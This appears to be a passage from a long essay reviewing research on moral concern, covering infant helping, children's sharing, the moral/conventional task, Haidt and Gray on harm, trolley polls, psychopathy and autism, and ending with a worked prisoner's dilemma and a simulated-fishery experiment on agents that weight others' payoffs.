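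Warneken and Tomasello thought their infants were too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help. Yet encouragement affected even younger infants in a 2017 experiment by Audun Dahl and colleagues, who tested 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. Those under 15 months helped twice as often if an adult encouraged and praised them, and they kept helping more after the adult stopped. Encouragement had no effect on the older infants. Some instruction may therefore help to start the habit, but it can hardly explain why an infant opens a cabinet for a stranger without being asked.

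Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. All three reliably handed their caretaker things she was reaching for, but they did not reliably help in the other kinds of task. Warneken and Tomasello suspected that the chimpanzees were willing to help in the other tasks but couldn't tell what she needed. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that some willingness to help requires much less than human intelligence, and that better understanding creates more opportunities to help.

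### Helpers and hinderers

Infants too young to help anyone may prefer those who do. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it back down. Given the chance to reach for either shape, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the circle had no eyes and did not move by itself. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists many similar results, including one in which five-month-olds reached for a puppet that had returned a dropped ball rather than one that had taken it away.

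A much larger study by the ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories, did not find the preference. The consortium tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them. About 49% chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the consortium's report, concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier research suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. The consortium used films so that every laboratory would show the same thing, whereas Hamlin's team had used live puppets, and this difference may have affected the result. But the original finding rested on 28 infants, and anyone who still relies on the hill experiment has to explain why the much larger sample showed no preference.

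In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping videos side by side. The babies looked longer at a figure helping another than at one hindering it, but only when the figures seemed to be interacting socially. Babies that young have had almost no time to be taught. But they can do little except look, and people look at things for many reasons besides approving of them.

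Infants' reactions to helpers could also be explained without assuming that they judge the helper's character. An infant who sees one puppet help another may infer only that the first cares about the second. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that several earlier results fit either explanation. Even a firm preference for helpers would not amount to concern for those they help, because an entirely selfish infant would also want helpful people around her. The toddlers who picked up the marker are better evidence of concern, since they did something for somebody else.

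### Sharing sweets

Picking up a marker costs a toddler nothing she values. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach, in *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008), had 229 Swiss children aged three to eight divide sweets between themselves and another child whom they could not identify and who could not pay them back. Each child made three choices. Writing the child's own share first, these were:

- (1, 1) or (1, 0), where avoiding an advantage costs the child nothing
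- (1, 1) or (1, 2), where the child can give the other an extra sweet for free
- (1, 1) or (2, 0), where equality costs the child a sweet

When the partner came from their own playschool or school, only 8.7% of three- and four-year-olds gave up a sweet in the third choice, compared with 22% of five- and six-year-olds and 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds. In the first two choices, the younger children's decisions did not differ significantly from chance, but 78% of the oldest group chose equality in the first choice and 80% in the second. One of the key variables was miscoded, but correcting it does not change the main conclusions.

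In the second choice, four out of five children aged seven or eight stopped their partner from having a second sweet, although they would have lost nothing by allowing it. Parfit thought that levelling down of this kind was not an improvement in any respect. Over the same years, the proportion of children who gave their partner as much as possible in both of the choices where this took nothing from them fell from 43% to 16%. So the children developed a stronger preference for equal shares rather than a general wish to benefit others, and part of that preference may have been a dislike of having less than their partner.

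Young children know that they should share equally before they act on that judgement. Science Codex reports experiments in which children aged three to eight all agreed that they should share their stickers equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they were not deceiving themselves about how they would behave.

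A 2015 study by Peter Blake and colleagues compared children in seven societies. As they grew older, children in all seven came to reject divisions that gave them less than a partner. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in the United States, Canada and Uganda. A dislike of being worse off seems to develop almost everywhere, while a willingness to give up an advantage depends more on where the child grows up.

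The Swiss children were also far from impartial. At seven and eight, only 12% gave up a sweet for a child from another school, compared with 45% for a child from their own. Older children shared more with schoolmates but not with outsiders. Fehr and colleagues suggest that altruism and group loyalty may have evolved together because of conflict between groups, but they also note that teachers endorse equality as a rule.

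### Natural and justified

Experiments like these can distinguish between some explanations of where concern for others comes from. If five-day-old babies react to helping, they cannot have been taught to. If children in different societies become less alike as they get older, upbringing is at least part of the explanation.

No such experiment can show that the concern is justified. The Swiss children became more willing to share and more partial to their own school at the same ages, so if an early, natural origin justified the sharing, it would also justify the favouritism. Railton, who thinks children learn most of their moral understanding, writes that "innateness is not validity". Having to learn a belief does not count against it either. Children have to learn long division, which is correct, and many people's untaught expectations about how a thrown ball will move are wrong.

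### What a teacher can permit

Most four-year-olds will accept that children may wear pyjamas to nursery school if a teacher says so, but most will say that hitting each other is still wrong even if she allows it. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel based a test, the moral/conventional task, on this difference. A researcher describes a transgression and asks how serious it is, whether it would be wrong if there were no rule against it, whether someone in authority could permit it, whether it would be wrong in another place, and why it is wrong.

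In 1981 his colleague Judith Smetana put questions of this kind to 44 preschool children. They thought that hitting a classmate or taking her things was worse than skipping story time, and would be wrong even without a rule against it. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures. Railton argues that parents are unlikely to have taught children this distinction, since few would reward a child for noticing the limits of parental authority. In a later essay, Railton reports that three- and four-year-olds will also resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

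Larry Nucci and Turiel asked devout Christian and Jewish children about God's authority. Most thought that working on the day of rest would be fine if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would be wrong even if God commanded it. These children treated rules about the day of rest as binding but not as moral rules in Turiel's sense, so they would have disagreed with the believer who holds that gathering wood on the Sabbath is morally wrong only because God forbids it.

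The philosopher Daniel Kelly and colleagues objected in 2007 that psychologists had tested too narrow a range of harms, mostly ones from the playground. In their online survey, many adults thought that time and authority could make a harmful act permissible. One question described a ship's officer who whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. About half thought this was acceptable 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, but only a small minority thought it acceptable today. Most accepted the physical abuse of elite soldiers in training if the Pentagon had approved it, but few did if the Pentagon had forbidden it.

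Turiel's defenders reply that people who accept the whipping see it as a punishment that keeps a dangerous ship in order. Paulo Sousa and colleagues found that harms show the full moral pattern when people also see them as unjust. This is a reasonable defence of the children's results, because hitting a classmate for no reason is plainly unjust. But it changes the original claim, because the test can now pick out moral rules only if someone already has a view about which harms are unjust. The problem also extends beyond the whipping case. In 2015, Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported that people in seven societies judged harmful acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had approved of them.

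Psychologists have also used the task with violent offenders. With ordinary children, it shows that the very young distinguish unprovoked harm from breaches of custom and think the harm is wrong even if a teacher permits it. But this does not show that everything people regard as moral involves harm.

### Siblings in a cabin

Jonathan Haidt, an American psychologist, has long argued that morality is about more than harm. In 1993, he and two colleagues told 360 children and adults in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating the family dog after a car had killed it. Well-off Americans tended to treat these acts as matters of taste or custom. Most other groups thought the acts were wrong everywhere and should be stopped or punished, even though they often agreed that nobody was hurt.

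Haidt's best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say that this was wrong. When pressed, they mention birth defects or emotional damage, which the story seems to exclude, and some insist that it is wrong although they can't say why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. He and others also developed moral foundations theory, the view that people have several distinct moral sensitivities. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and American conservatives give the last three more weight than liberals do.

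Railton thinks Haidt's subjects may have had a good reason for their judgment. He imagines another brother and sister, Janet and Matt, who play Russian roulette on holiday. Neither is hurt, and they too feel closer afterwards, but what they did was still wrong because one of them might have died. Julie and Mark likewise took a serious risk of harming each other, even though it ended well. In support of Railton, Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow.

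Kurt Gray, another American psychologist, goes further and argues that all moral judgement involves perceived harm. On his account, people think of a wrong as someone harming a vulnerable victim, and the more harm they perceive, the more immoral the act seems. In 2014, he and two colleagues found that people were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly. This suggests that people don't invent the victims afterwards to justify their disgust, since they would then be expected to see fewer victims when they had less time.

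Haidt's side has good evidence too. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported in 2011 that people largely excuse someone who poisons another person by accident, but are less forgiving of someone who unknowingly sleeps with a sibling, which suggests that people judge harmful and impure acts differently. Gray replies that researchers' examples of impurity are also much stranger than their examples of harm, and that this strangeness may explain the results.

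Gray has more recently tried to explain political disagreement without separate moral foundations. Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues reported in 2024 that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Liberals see the environment and marginalised groups as especially easy to harm, while conservatives give relatively more weight to harm to the sacred and to powerful people such as police officers. In a 2025 review, Gray and Samuel Pratt argued that perceived harm can also account for moral judgement across cultures.

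Gray's account of how people think is plausible, but it stretches the word "harm". If burning a Bible counts as harming God, then a moral judgement can concern harm without concerning anyone's welfare in the sense that matters to the hospital's patients. Nor does his account make moral judgement impartial, since it also fits people who see victims mainly among their own kind. If Haidt is right, care for others is still one of the foundations of morality, but the other foundations can conflict with it.

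### Maps that leave the child out

Railton attributes children's early moral abilities to the non-egocentric maps of other people's goals that they build through general learning. An infant who assumed that everyone wants what she wants would often predict their behavior wrongly.

Railton illustrates this with an adult who plays favourites. To a child who is the favourite today, the adult seems nice. But favourites change, so she will predict the adult better if she represents how the adult treats people in general. There is evidence that children build up such information. By 12 months, infants can tell an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling. As they get older, they increasingly trust an accurate stranger over a familiar caregiver who makes mistakes.

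This explains how a child could learn that an act hurts somebody without an innate list of moral rules. Even with such a list, she would still need to recognise harm. But knowing what other people want is equally useful to a bully, so Railton looks for separate evidence that children care about the wants and harms they represent. At nine or ten months, infants begin to respond to another baby's distress by attending to that baby rather than just getting upset themselves, and in their second year they increasingly try to comfort people.

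His most striking example is children who, from about the age of six, refuse to eat meat although their families do. They mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. They cannot have been copying their parents, and the animals will never repay them. But such children are unusual, so the example shows what children can learn rather than what most of them learn.

General learning can produce bias as easily as concern. A child who meets only one kind of person will understand everyone else poorly. Railton notes that unconscious prejudice does not seem fully established until about age six, and that children from stigmatised groups often absorb the prejudice against their own group. He finds this hopeful, since children who learn prejudice from a skewed sample of people might unlearn it from a better one. It also means that a child in a prejudiced society may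 become prejudiced because she learns well.

### Trolleys in a lecture hall

Railton has also polled his ethics students at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys. In each case below, a trolley will kill five workers unless the student acts, and acting will kill one other person.

In Switch, the student can pull a lever that sends the trolley onto a side track where one worker is standing. In Footbridge, she can push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. In Wave, she can wave the five workers off the track, but another worker will see her and step onto it. In Beckon, she can beckon to a large man, who will walk into the trolley's path and stop it.

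Students answered anonymously with handheld keypads. Another question asked whether they would trust a friend or roommate more, less or the same after learning he had acted this way. The figures are from one year, and 33 to 45 students answered each question.

| Case | Should act | Should not act | Would trust him less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 13% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 59% | 78% |
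| Wave | 87% | 13% | 13% |
| Beckon | 42% | 58% | 79% |

The psychologist Joshua Greene's popular explanation of the difference between Switch and Footbridge is that the thought of shoving someone to his death sets off an emotional alarm. This does not explain Beckon, where nobody shoves anyone. The gesture can't be the problem either, since the student makes a similar one in Wave. Another explanation is that in Footbridge and Beckon the student uses a man's body to stop the trolley, whereas in Switch and Wave the death is a side effect. But 90% of the students would also pull the lever in a case called Loop, where the trolley would circle back and kill the five if a man on the side track did not stop it.

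Railton suggests that the students were imagining what sort of person could push the man. About 41% thought they should push him, but none would trust a friend more for having done it. If the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of the class thought both that pushing was right and that someone who did it was less trustworthy.

He calls the polls "suggestive only". The students answered several related questions in a row and saw each result on a screen before the next question. With about forty students, a figure like 59% could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Railton says in a later essay that about 75% of his students typically reject pushing, so this class was probably unusual. But the contrast between the two pairs of cases has appeared every year, which makes it more credible than any of the percentages.

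Another of Railton's polls bears on impartiality. At first, only 38% of the students thought that manufacturers should program a self-driving car to hit a wall and kill its passenger rather than run over five pedestrians. Railton gave them no argument for the program, but he asked where they had pictured themselves, which gave them a reason to notice whose position they had taken. Two thirds said inside the car. When he repeated the original question, 57% approved of the program, and a week later 63% did.

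People lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question, so Railton also cites an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues with real money and real, mildly painful electric shocks. On the whole, people gave up more money to prevent a shock to a stranger than to prevent one to themselves. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, unless they were paying to avoid feeling guilty. But they were deciding whether to cause harm, and the same people may do little to help a stranger.

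### Caring about everyone and sacrificing a few

Psychologists often call pushing the man in Footbridge the "utilitarian" answer. Utilitarians would presumably push because they care equally about all six people, but someone who cared very little about any of them might push too. In 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people more willing to push tended to score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits and lower on a measure of altruism.

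A questionnaire published in 2018 measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. One is impartial beneficence, the belief that people should promote everyone's welfare equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. A typical item is the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other is instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt innocent people when this does more good overall, for instance by torturing one person to save many.

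In the general public, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were only weakly related. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern and to identify with humanity as a whole, while people who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and more psychopathic traits. Philosophers who accept utilitarianism score high on both, but the two usually don't go together in people who have never thought about the theory.

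The trolley cases are therefore a poor test of impartial concern. The cost-cutting hospital system would push the man if five deaths cost more than one. The beneficence scale is a better test, but it measures belief in equal weight, so someone who believes only in equal standing may get a low score.

### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, and psychologists have since tested how imagining a similar veil affects people's moral judgments. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one case, a hospital could take oxygen from a patient to save nine earthquake victims. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people, as in Harsanyi's version of the veil. They were more likely than the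 others to approve of saving the nine, which is not surprising, since they had imagined a nine in ten chance of being one of those saved.

In 2023, a team led by Laura Weidinger at Google DeepMind obtained an answer closer to Rawls's. In five studies with 2,508 people, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group with a task such as harvesting trees, where some members had a better position than others. The assistant could either help where this would produce the largest total harvest or help whoever was worst off. People who did not know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did, and they mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference in choices.

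Participants' choices affected what they earned, so those who didn't know their position might have been insuring themselves against a bad one. Weidinger's team therefore let participants choose again after learning their position, when some could gain by switching. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their original principle. Some may only have wanted to seem consistent, but insurance can't explain why a participant who knows she is well placed would keep choosing to help someone else.

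## Clinical studies of people with intelligence but little concern

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described a patient who could talk about love, goodness and tragedy but seemed unmoved by any of them. Cleckley compared him to a colour-blind person and remarked on his "sharp intelligence". Researchers could not ethically create such a case, but if Cleckley's description was accurate, patients like him let them test whether a person can lack concern for others while their intelligence is intact.

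Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. About 1% of people have it, according to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. Assessors usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. They interview the person, read their records and score 20 traits from 0 to 2. Hare's threshold for a diagnosis is 30 out of a possible 40. The traits cover feelings and dealings with people, such as lack of remorse and superficial charm, as well as way of life, such as impulsiveness and behaviour problems from an early age.

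Lack of remorse and lack of empathy count towards the score, so it is unsurprising that people with high scores are callous. It is more useful to ask whether they also fail to understand right and wrong or to reason well. If they fail at either, they are not the test case that Cleckley's description suggests.

### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. Participants in the task judge, among other things, whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Blair expected the psychopaths to treat hitting someone like talking in class, as wrong only because of a rule. Instead, they said both kinds of act would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. They were also much less likely than the other offenders to mention a victim's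 welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair suggested that the men couldn't tell which rules mattered most, so they condemned everything in order to seem reformed. He thought the underlying problem was a weak response to other people's distress. In 1997, he and his colleagues found that psychopathic men's skin reacted less than other men's to pictures of crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures, such as a shark's mouth.

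The 1995 result rests on very few people. Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them and asked which ones, so a prisoner could no longer look virtuous by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some groups of psychopathic traits did.

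Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new task was easier because it revealed how many acts belonged in each category. Prisoners also had to say what most people would think, which they could do without agreeing, just as an anthropologist can predict what a society will condemn without condemning it herself. Prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did do worse on the task, as Blair's theory would predict.

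Levy describes a study of young people in which those with high psychopathy scores could tell moral from conventional breaches, but could not reliably use the question about authority to do so. Sackris therefore goes too far in writing that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. The evidence suggests that psychopaths can usually recognise what other people consider morally wrong, but it is less clear whether they agree. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affect both people's own standards and their understanding of society's.

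### "Don't care"

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. The men answered 21 dilemmas about harming someone, usually to help others. The harm was impersonal in seven, such as diverting a trolley, and personal in 14, such as pushing a man off a bridge. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopaths also gave fairly typical answers when asked how important it was to keep promises or not to steal. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas normally without normal emotions, and that psychopaths lack the motivation to act on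 what they know.

The dilemmas are a weak test of moral knowledge, because people with excellent moral knowledge disagree about many of them. The question was also "Would you?", which is about what a person would do rather than what is right. A French study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that the two questions can produce different results. Standard dilemmas also mostly test abstract principles, but *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements about frightening others.

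With only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would help other people, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups did. The reported checklist scores also contain an error. Cima and colleagues counted men as psychopaths if they scored at least 26, and reported an average of 27.08 with a standard deviation of 8.61. Scores between 26 and 40 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 4.

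This experiment gives even less support to the claim that psychopaths don't care, because it did not measure caring. Cima and colleagues pointed to the psychopaths' crimes, but the other offenders had also committed murder and sexual offences, at slightly higher rates. Economic games provide better evidence. In 2010, Michael Koenigs and colleagues had prisoners divide money with another person who had to accept whatever they gave. Psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety gave away less than prisoners who were not psychopaths.

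*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was .16 for choices in dilemmas and .10 for the quality of moral reasoning. The second figure could easily be due to chance. The average correlation was .18 in published studies but only .03 in unpublished ones, so even these small figures may be too high.

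Marshall and colleagues also analysed questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant. People with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm (r = −.26). This correlation is modest, but it is larger than those for dilemmas and reasoning, and the weight people give to harm is closer to a measure of concern. The correlation for loyalty was only −.07, which could be due to chance.

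Sackris draws a more radical conclusion from the weak results. He argues that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, so a disorder could not disable moral judgement and leave the rest of a person's judgement intact. He also thinks dulled emotions could not explain a purely moral problem, because psychopaths would then struggle to choose their food and clothes too. This is a good argument against a damaged moral faculty, but a person can still feel strongly about his own meals and hardly care whether someone else goes hungry. The cost-cutting hospital system has no damaged moral part either, and it uses the same forecasts as the system that cares about patients.

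### Taking another person's perspective on request

Psychopaths might fail to care because they don't notice what other people are going through. Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested this in 2013 by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of two hands touching, some lovingly and some painfully. The psychopaths showed less activity in brain areas that are active when people feel such things themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

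Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found something similar with a simpler task in 2018. Prisoners saw a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls and had to say how many dots they themselves could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number, because they take in its view without meaning to. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores slowed down less, but they could report the figure's view when asked.

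A con man needs to know what his victim believes, and these results suggest how he could know this without being troubled by it. They are also some evidence against the idea that psychopaths understand others perfectly, because a person who takes someone else's perspective only when it is useful will miss a good deal of harm that he isn't looking for.

### Psychopathy and IQ

Railton thinks psychopathy tends to harm general intelligence, as one would expect if concern and intelligence develop together. He thinks the popular picture of the psychopath as a brilliant, controlled schemer is mistaken.

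People with higher psychopathy scores do only slightly worse on IQ tests, on average. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy. This means that a person whose psychopathy score is one standard deviation higher would, on average, have an IQ about one point lower. An earlier meta-analysis of 48 samples, published by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues in 2013, found no consistent relationship in either direction.

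With a correlation this weak, many people can be both intelligent and callous. If IQ and psychopathy both followed bell curves and had a correlation of −.07, about 12% of the people with the highest 1% of psychopathy scores would have an IQ above 115, compared with 16% of people in general.

The total also combines traits that have opposite links to intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that charm and manipulativeness went with slightly higher intelligence, while callousness and lack of guilt went with slightly lower intelligence. Railton would expect the second result, but the link is too weak to show that intelligence depends on concern. The causation could also run the other way, if children who find learning hard have worse experiences with other people and grow up more callous.

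### Impulse control and planning

IQ tests don't capture everything that Railton means by intelligence. He points to psychopaths' poor attention and impulse control, and to research in which they have trouble foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. He thinks this trouble helps explain why they struggle to maintain long-term plans and relationships.

Joseph Newman and colleagues demonstrated a problem of this kind in 1987 with a card game. Prisoners could win or lose a little money with each card and could stop whenever they liked. At first nearly every card won, but the chance of winning fell steadily. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more money than the others. When the researchers displayed a record of past results and made everyone wait five seconds after each card, the psychopaths stopped about as sensibly as the other prisoners. They could evidently understand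 the game, but without the forced wait they did not pause to notice that the odds had changed.

Antisocial people do worse, on average, on tests of planning, self-control and flexible thinking. James Ogilvie and colleagues combined 126 studies in 2011 and found an average gap of 0.44 standard deviations between antisocial people and comparison groups. That is roughly equivalent to a correlation of −.2, about three times as large as the correlation between psychopathy and IQ. But the studies covered antisocial behaviour of all kinds, including ordinary criminality, and most antisocial people are not psychopaths.

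Another problem with using poor planning as evidence for Railton's claim is that Hare's checklist gives points for impulsiveness and for a lack of realistic long-term goals. People who score highly on it will therefore tend to plan badly even if callousness has no effect on planning. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to study people who are callous but not impulsive.

Intelligent people with little concern for others are hard to find in prison, where most of the research takes place. Aharoni and Kiehl (2013), in *Evading Justice*, note that "successful" psychopaths are thought to escape study for this reason. In 2001, Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues looked for them through temporary work agencies in Los Angeles. They found 13 men with high psychopathy scores who admitted to crimes but had no convictions. These men did better on a test of flexible thinking than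 both convicted psychopaths and men with low psychopathy scores. The sample is small, but the result suggests that bad planning is more typical of psychopaths who get caught than of callous people in general.

### Moral concern without easy mind-reading

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett challenged Hume's view that morality depends on empathy. Psychopaths seem to support this view, since they lack both. But many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling, and on the account of autism common at the time, they also lack empathy. Many of them are still conscientious, care about fairness and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. A lack of empathy therefore can't be enough to explain the psychopath's indifference.

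Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs something closer to what Kant had in mind, a concern to find out what one has reason to do and to do it. She thought psychopaths wreck their own plans as well as other people's lives because they lack this concern even when their own interests are at stake. Her explanation resembles Nagel's comparison between ignoring one's own future and ignoring other people. It fits the prisoners who kept turning over cards, but not the unconvicted men in Los Angeles.

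Her argument depends on what empathy means, because working out that a friend is sad differs from being moved by it. Autism seems mainly to affect the first. In 2010, Alice Jones, Essi Viding and colleagues compared boys aged 9 to 16. Autistic boys had difficulty with tasks that involved working out what people were thinking, but said they cared about victims of aggression as much as other boys did. Boys with psychopathic tendencies had no significant difficulty with these tasks, but said they cared less about the victims. In 1999, Blair had found that autistic children's skin responded to pictures of people in distress.

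Autism is good evidence that a person can care about others without being good at reading their minds. It does not show that reason could produce that concern without feeling. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued in 2008 that autistic people's moral lives have emotional sources of their own. The difficulty in reading minds may also be partly mutual. The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, points out that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too.

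Someone who cares about others still needs to know what will help or hurt them. An autistic man who cares deeply about his sister may tell her bluntly that her new business will fail, and not realise that he has hurt her until she says so. He will then probably be sorry and try not to do it again. A psychopath might know beforehand how much the remark would hurt her, but not care.

### Judging an accident

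Suppose a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, and the friend dies. To judge her fairly, one has to consider both her innocent belief and her friend's death. Liane Young and other researchers have presented stories like this to autistic adults and psychopathic prisoners.

In a 2011 study by Young, Joseph Moran and colleagues, most people thought causing harm by accident was less wrong than trying and failing to poison someone. A small group of autistic adults did not reliably make that distinction, although they could answer simple questions about what people believed. In 2012, Young, Koenigs and colleagues compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 other prisoners. The psychopaths were more willing to call accidental harm permissible, but judged deliberate harm and failed attempts much as the others did.

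One explanation is that the autistic adults gave less weight to the woman's belief and the psychopaths gave less weight to her friend's death. If so, the two groups differ from most people in opposite directions, and together they are better evidence that perspective-taking and concern can vary independently than either group would be alone. The other prisoners presumably also had practice at claiming that they meant no harm, so such practice probably doesn't explain the psychopaths' answers.

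### How complete the separation is

All these studies report differences between averages. Psychopathic prisoners gave away less money, but they still gave some, and a score of 30 on the checklist doesn't mean that someone has no concern for anybody. Meffert's scans also suggest that psychopaths can respond to another person's pain when they try. The studies therefore show that people can have much less concern than usual without a large loss of intelligence. They don't identify a highly intelligent person with no concern at all, a case that would directly support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal.

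The diagnosis itself may be part of the problem. Two people can reach the same total on the checklist with quite different traits, one mainly cold and manipulative, the other mainly reckless. An average across such a mixed group could hide a few people who have no concern for others, or there may be no such people. Larsen argues that the test results seem to undermine theories that explain psychopathy by an emotional impairment, and in the 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked* he attacks the diagnosis as a whole. If he is right, psychopathy is a poor test case, but anyone who thinks that callous traits and intelligence depend on one another would still have to explain why the link between them is weak.

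Studies of psychopaths also don't test the social part of Railton's argument. Their subjects grew up among people who mostly cooperated, so these studies can't show whether a whole community of callous people could raise clever children.

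## Simulated agents that give weight to others' outcomes

Programmers can build a community of simulated agents that have no concern for one another, then change one number in each agent's goals to find out what concern adds.

Railton's idea of concern without warm feeling can be written as the weight one agent gives to another's utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet that other agent's goals. Devolder and Railton discussed this weighting in a 2022 interview, where Railton imagined a fleet of automated fishing boats. If each boat's utility function counts only its own catch, the boats will overfish, as people do. If each boat also gives some value to how well the others do, they can learn to fish sustainably.

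Railton added that the boats might cooperate because they could foresee that overfishing would put them all out of work. But foresight is not enough if each boat gains by taking more fish, whatever the others do.

### How much weight is enough

Two fishers who share a lake can face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can either hold back or overfish. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of value, and if both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, that fisher gets 5 and the other gets 0. A fisher who counts only their own payoff will overfish whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

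Now suppose each boat adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own. Its scores become:

| | Other boat holds back | Other boat overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Overfish | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If the other boat overfishes, holding back is better when 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, so *w* must exceed 1/4. If the other boat holds back, holding back is better when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, so *w* must exceed 2/3.

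With *w* at 0.1, the boats behave like selfish ones, so giving others Railton's "some weight" may have no effect. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each boat does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Once one boat overfishes, it keeps taking 5 while the other, out of concern, accepts 0. Each boat holds back whatever the other does only when *w* is above 2/3. These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If a boat that overfished alone got 4 instead of 5, both thresholds would be 1/3.

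### Saving the lake without sharing it

Like the utilitarian sum, a score weighted this way does not depend on how outcomes are distributed among the others. If a boat's score is its own catch plus *w* times the combined catch of two other boats, the score is the same whether those two catch 5 tons each or one of them catches all 10.

*Kant-Q* (2026) reports an experiment close to Railton's example. It uses a simulated fishery called GovSim, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents take as much as they choose, and whatever remains doubles, up to the limit. If five agents take 50 tons between them, the lake refills, so each can catch 10 tons a month and 120 in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and there are no more fish.

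The agents in *Kant-Q* learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to repeat those that earn more. When the reward was the whole group's catch, equivalent to setting *w* to 1, the lake survived the year and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each. But they divided the fish unevenly, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical catches. They had learned how much to take as a group, but had no reason to prefer an even split because the reward depended only on the total.

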